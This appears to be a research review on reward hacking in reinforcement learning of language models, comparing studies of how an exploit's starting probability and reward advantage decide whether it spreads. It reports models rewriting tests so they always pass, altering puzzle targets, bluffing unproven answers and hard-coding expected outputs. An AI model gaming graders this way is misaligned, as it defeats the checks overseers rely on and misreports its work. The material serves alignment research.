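One way to test the three views is to keep the flawed reward fixed, change how often the initial policy uses the exploit, and see whether training ends at a different policy. For a Bayesian learner, raising the exploit's starting probability from one in a million to one in a hundred favors the exploit by 9.2 nats, as much as two flawed labels did in the chair example. Under the plain policy gradient, the same change shortens the wait for the exploit by a factor of ten thousand. If prior volume keeps exploits out, an exploit that starts rare should still be rare at the end of training.

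### A grader that the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both. Most of the training reward depends on whether the test passes, and a small part depends on correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues also check the answer against the original puzzle, but they don't use that result in training. An answer that passes the edited test but doesn't solve the original puzzle is an exploit.

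In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A solution exists (83 − 96/6 − 10), but neither of two trained models found it. One rewrote the test so that it always passed. The other changed the target to 175, the value of its own expression.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to use an exploit. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they had the same loopholes available. This is weak evidence for any of the views, because each run included at most 160,000 attempts. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would appear at least once in only about 15% of runs of that length.

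Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models some examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and when it got stuck it sometimes tampered with the test. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, as developers commonly do, and 187 of these (about 1.2%) involved tampering. After this fine-tuning, the models still used exploits in almost none of their answers. But during reinforcement learning, the exploit rate peaked at 80 to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, while it stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

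In the best control, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned without the tampered answers, and everything else stayed the same. Exploits stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. Fewer than 200 examples determined whether this model learned to solve puzzles or to rewrite tests. The reward was identical in both runs, so a better score for the exploit was not enough to make the model learn it. This supports the view that the outcome is determined by which behaviors training can reach.

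It also partly supports people who rely on the prior, since training did not pick up the exploit when it started rare enough. But a starting share of 1.2%, or odds of about 82 to one against the exploit (4.4 nats), gave very little protection. The true starting odds could have been quite different, because the tampered examples came from puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve. The fine-tuned models may therefore have tampered much more often on hard puzzles, where honest work earns nothing, than on easy ones.

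The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the model used. When the primed Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it rewrote the test at least 99.9% of the time, while the unprimed Qwen2.5-3B always changed the target. Both exploits earn the same reward, so this fits the finding by Barzdukas and colleagues that training amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours is more common at the start. However, the two models differ in size, which may also have affected which exploit each one used.

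### Starting shares of 5, 10 and 20%

To vary the starting share more carefully, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on datasets of 2,000 examples, in which they had replaced honest solutions with tampered ones until these made up 5, 10 or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the starting share affected only how quickly exploit use rose, and all three versions ended up using exploits in about 80% of answers. In the other two models, it also affected the final level. With the 5% dataset, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10 or 20%, both reached roughly 45 to 52%.

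If the better fit eventually wins, a lower starting probability should delay the exploit without preventing it, which is what happened with Llama. The Qwen results are harder to explain this way. The difference between 5% and 20% is only 1.6 nats, which a Bayesian learner would soon make up.

GRPO may explain this. Once a model solves a puzzle honestly on every attempt, all the answers in the group earn the same reward, and nothing pushes it towards the exploit on that puzzle. So if the model learns to solve puzzles honestly early enough, the exploit can lose its advantage. The runs may also have ended too soon.

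Qwen2.5-3B used exploits in about 60% of answers without priming, and less often after priming with 100 tampered examples and 1,900 honest ones. The honest examples probably made it better at the puzzles. Fine-tuning changes how much reward honest work earns as well as how likely the exploit is, so researchers who measure only the exploit's likelihood can misread the result. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after 100 tampered examples out of 2,000 than after 187 out of 15,599, but the larger dataset also contained eight times as many honest solutions.

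### Setting the starting probability exactly

Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing all of a model's training data themselves. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* trained small language models on nine million scripted text games. In these games, a key usually opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the hammer succeeds about 57% of the time and the key about 35%. The rate at which the scripted players tried the hammer at that point ranged from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000, and the models learned to try it about as often as the players did.

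The rare behaviour here is the correct one, but GRPO responds only to reward, so a rare exploit with the same advantage should spread in the same way.

When the hammer's starting probability was one in 23, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch to it through reinforcement learning. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead reduced the hammer's probability by between a quarter and a half, because most of the rewards still came from using the key. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs starting from one in 232 learned to switch.

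This depends mostly on how many groups of attempts are expected to contain at least one in which the model switches and wins. Researchers can calculate that number from the initial policy before training. In a curve fitted to 400 runs, a run has a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80.

This gives the third view its best quantitative support. At a starting probability of one in 232, an even chance of the switch takes about four times the usual amount of training, and at a tenth of that probability it takes about 40 times. Required training therefore grows in proportion to 1/p0, as in the earlier waiting-time calculation for the plain policy gradient. The figure of 35 isn't universal. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, and all these models had at most 85 million parameters.

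Chance strongly affects the outcome near the threshold. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test objects, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and the other 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes, so a single run near the threshold is weak evidence about the model being trained.

### When honest work doesn't pay

A behaviour can be common at the start and still need to change before it earns anything. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard coding problems. Code that ran earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. The models could replace the tests with their own, though nobody told them to. In both models, and with each of five random seeds, training went through three phases:

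- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many answers replaced the tests, but mostly without success, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own code failed.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models went back to writing honest solutions, few of which were correct.
- **From step 25:** The models replaced the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini replaced the tests in 99.9% of its answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. The same models solved 15.2% and 6.8% when they were trained without ever being able to edit the tests.

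Despite the early failures, a subtler version of the exploit appeared after only about 15 steps of 256 attempts each. In an earlier example, by contrast, an AI that gets caught a few times might never try a subtler version. The penalty for leaving the initial policy was too weak to prevent the exploit here, since β was only 0.001.

Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because honest work earned so little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to replacing tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer of them, did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, and the exploit returned sooner as the limit fell. This limit doesn't change the reward for either behaviour; it only slows the growth of honest solving. The result therefore suggests that whichever behaviour improves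 faster can leave the other with little to gain.

Khalifa and colleagues changed the exploit's reward instead. Starting from the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model cheated. All three penalties brought exploits below 20%, and larger penalties reduced them further. Even with the smallest penalty, cheating still earned a reward of 0.75 on puzzles the model couldn't solve. This supports the second view's emphasis on the size of the advantage, though the method relies on detecting every act of cheating.

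### A threshold in the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the size of the advantage more finely. In their main task, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The answer "derivable" gets a reward of b even without a proof. The answer "underivable" gets a reward of r, but only if a checker accepts the supporting list of everything that does follow, which the model gets right with probability p. When the conclusion doesn't follow, bluffing with "derivable" always gets b and an honest attempt gets pr on average, so the bluff has the higher expected reward when pr/b is below 1.

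Across seven set-ups, including two coding models and a mathematics task, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with pr/b above 1. In the main set-up, the model started 99% honest. At a pr/b of 0.80, where the bluff earned 25% more reward than an honest attempt, honesty fell to 3% or less. The exploit started at about 1% and took over within 100 steps because it earned moderately more reward. This is strong evidence for the second view, at least for exploits that the model already tries fairly often.

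Just below the threshold, the initial advantage predicted the outcome poorly. At a pr/b of 0.95, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85% in all four runs. With practice, the model raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.07. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers with a fixed probability of 0.77, whether or not the supporting list was right. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting more lists right did not increase it, and honesty collapsed in every run.

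Another comparison used two versions of the same model on a harder task, with the same r and b. One version had already been trained with a reward given only for verified answers. The two began about equally honest, at 94.2% and 96.5%, but p was 0.66 without the extra training and 0.77 with it. The version without it fell to between 4 and 15% honest, while the other never went below 67%. Models with nearly equal starting odds can therefore end up behaving very differently if one is better at honest work.

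A simple comparison of two behaviours also leaves out a side effect. Learning to answer "derivable" on questions where it is right makes the model more likely to give that answer on other questions. Runs slightly above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

These experiments concern one kind of task at a time, but a model could also learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The toy model in *Physics of RL* covers this case. If an AI reasons about the grader with probability p and otherwise uses a task-specific skill, and these approaches earn s and l on average, the expected reward is

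$$J=p\,s+(1-p)\,l .$$

The starting value of p is the *starting propensity*, and s − l is the *skill gap*. Both skills improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. The speed at which a skill improves is its *learnability*. *Transfer* is how much a gain in one environment carries over to another.

With a single environment, the log odds of reasoning about the grader rise at a rate of p(1 − p)(s − l), so if p is small the specific skill may close the gap before reward-seeking has spread. Integrating the equation for small p gives an approximate condition for reward-seeking to win:

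$$\int (s-l)\,dt>\frac{1}{p_0},$$

where p0 is the starting propensity and the integral runs until the gap closes. Suppose s stays at 0.8 while l rises from 0.2 with a learnability of 1. The integral is then only about 3.9, so reward-seeking would have to start at roughly 25%. It can also win without an initial skill gap if its own skill improves fast enough.

Adding environments helps when reasoning about the grader transfers between environments but the specific skills don't. If each gain transfers at half strength, N environments multiply the integral by (N + 1)/2. A starting propensity of one in 1,000 then requires about 510 environments, and one in 10,000 about 5,100. The full simulations also needed more varied training when the starting propensity was smaller, including when some environments were more alike than others.

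These are simulations, and their assumptions could bias the results in either direction. A commenter objects that the model has no penalty for the extra reasoning, which makes reward-seeking look too easy. The model also assumes that task-specific skill never helps a reward-seeker, which makes reward-seeking look too hard. Countdown-Code offers some evidence that such skill can transfer. After training only on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the visible tests in 38% of its passing solutions to a separate coding benchmark, up from 3% originally. This exploit was different from the one it had learned on the puzzles.

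### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately makes the exploit likely from the start. The designers tell the model during training that it may use the loophole, then remove this instruction at deployment. They hope training will reinforce following an instruction instead of a general tendency to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of answers during training and almost never did so once the instruction was removed. The exploit rate during training, which is the measure the three views argue about, therefore mostly didn't carry over to use. Forbidding the exploit worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B. With a mild warning, the model exploited less but solved only about 40% of puzzles, and with a stricter one it solved none.

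Inoculation prompting can fail if every training prompt contains the instruction to cheat, because a model that cheats only when told to then earns exactly the same reward as one that always cheats. Which of the two training produces depends on the prior or on which it reaches first. Anders and Alex argue in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that paying attention to an instruction that never changes takes extra computation, so reinforcement learning may favour models that ignore it and cheat regardless. They cite two studies in which models trained with inoculation prompting still cheated at test time.

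Anders and Alex propose changing the initial policy's motives instead. Before reinforcement learning, designers would teach the model a mild desire to score well on its current task, so that any cheating reinforces this desire rather than a more dangerous one. In deployment, they would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, so the desire should no longer influence its behavior. This is a sensible use of the prior, but Anders and Alex give no experimental results, and they worry that the desire for a high score could displace the model's better motives.

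A simulation by Geodesic shows why the starting motives could matter. Two motives led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. The motive that was more common at the start grew, as with any two equally rewarded behaviours. The reward curves looked the same whichever motive grew, so designers could not have used them to tell which one they were reinforcing.

### Predicting the switch in advance

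In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when exploits would take over. They recorded 325 runs on coding problems with one of two loopholes, and dated each takeover to the first step at which half of the answers used an exploit. A higher starting rate didn't always bring an earlier takeover. The timing varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, even among runs that started from the same policy.

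Exploits tended to appear earlier when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped together at a stage when few honest answers could compete. Exploits also appeared earlier with larger groups, meaning more attempts per problem. In the hammer experiments, larger groups made a rare behaviour less likely to spread, but the total number of attempts was fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups. Here, larger groups add attempts to every step, so the two results need not conflict.

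The shortcut that was most common at first did not always become the main one, either. When models could see some of the tests, they often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass them, and much more rarely wrote the expected outputs directly into the code. Writing in the outputs still became the main shortcut, perhaps because it passed the visible tests more reliably.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of honest success, exploitation and failure on each problem. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the takeover time for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. They also used the simulator to choose new problem orders, which delayed the takeover by 97% on average. However, the simulator has to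 be fitted to runs on the same problems, and the exploit may already have spread in those runs. It doesn't calculate the takeover time from the prior odds and the reward advantage.

The starting rate may also fail to reflect what a model has learned but rarely uses. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a test based on answers that satisfy the grader but fail the real task. Scores on this test rose about 40 steps before the exploit rate did, and they helped predict exploitation even while it was rare.

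Bottman and Oblomkov have come closest to predicting results in advance. For the harder task at a pr/b of 0.92, they fitted a model to runs at other ratios and recorded its forecast before the new runs finished. The forecast was that honesty had a 4 to 13% chance of winning in each run with a checker, and that every run with random payment would collapse. Honesty won in none of the three runs with a checker, and all three runs with random payment collapsed. However, they varied the reward and never made the bluff thousands of times rarer.

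The missing experiment would measure the prior odds, the fit advantage and the amount of training together. Researchers could give copies of one model starting probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000, while keeping their honest skill the same. They could set several reward gaps with a penalty, as in Countdown-Code, repeat each combination with many seeds, and record the expected switching time beforehand. With the reward gap fixed, each tenfold drop in starting probability should add a constant amount of training under Bayes' rule. The same drop should multiply the training needed by about ten under the plain policy gradient, and by about 3.2 under GRPO with large groups if honest attempts earn nothing.
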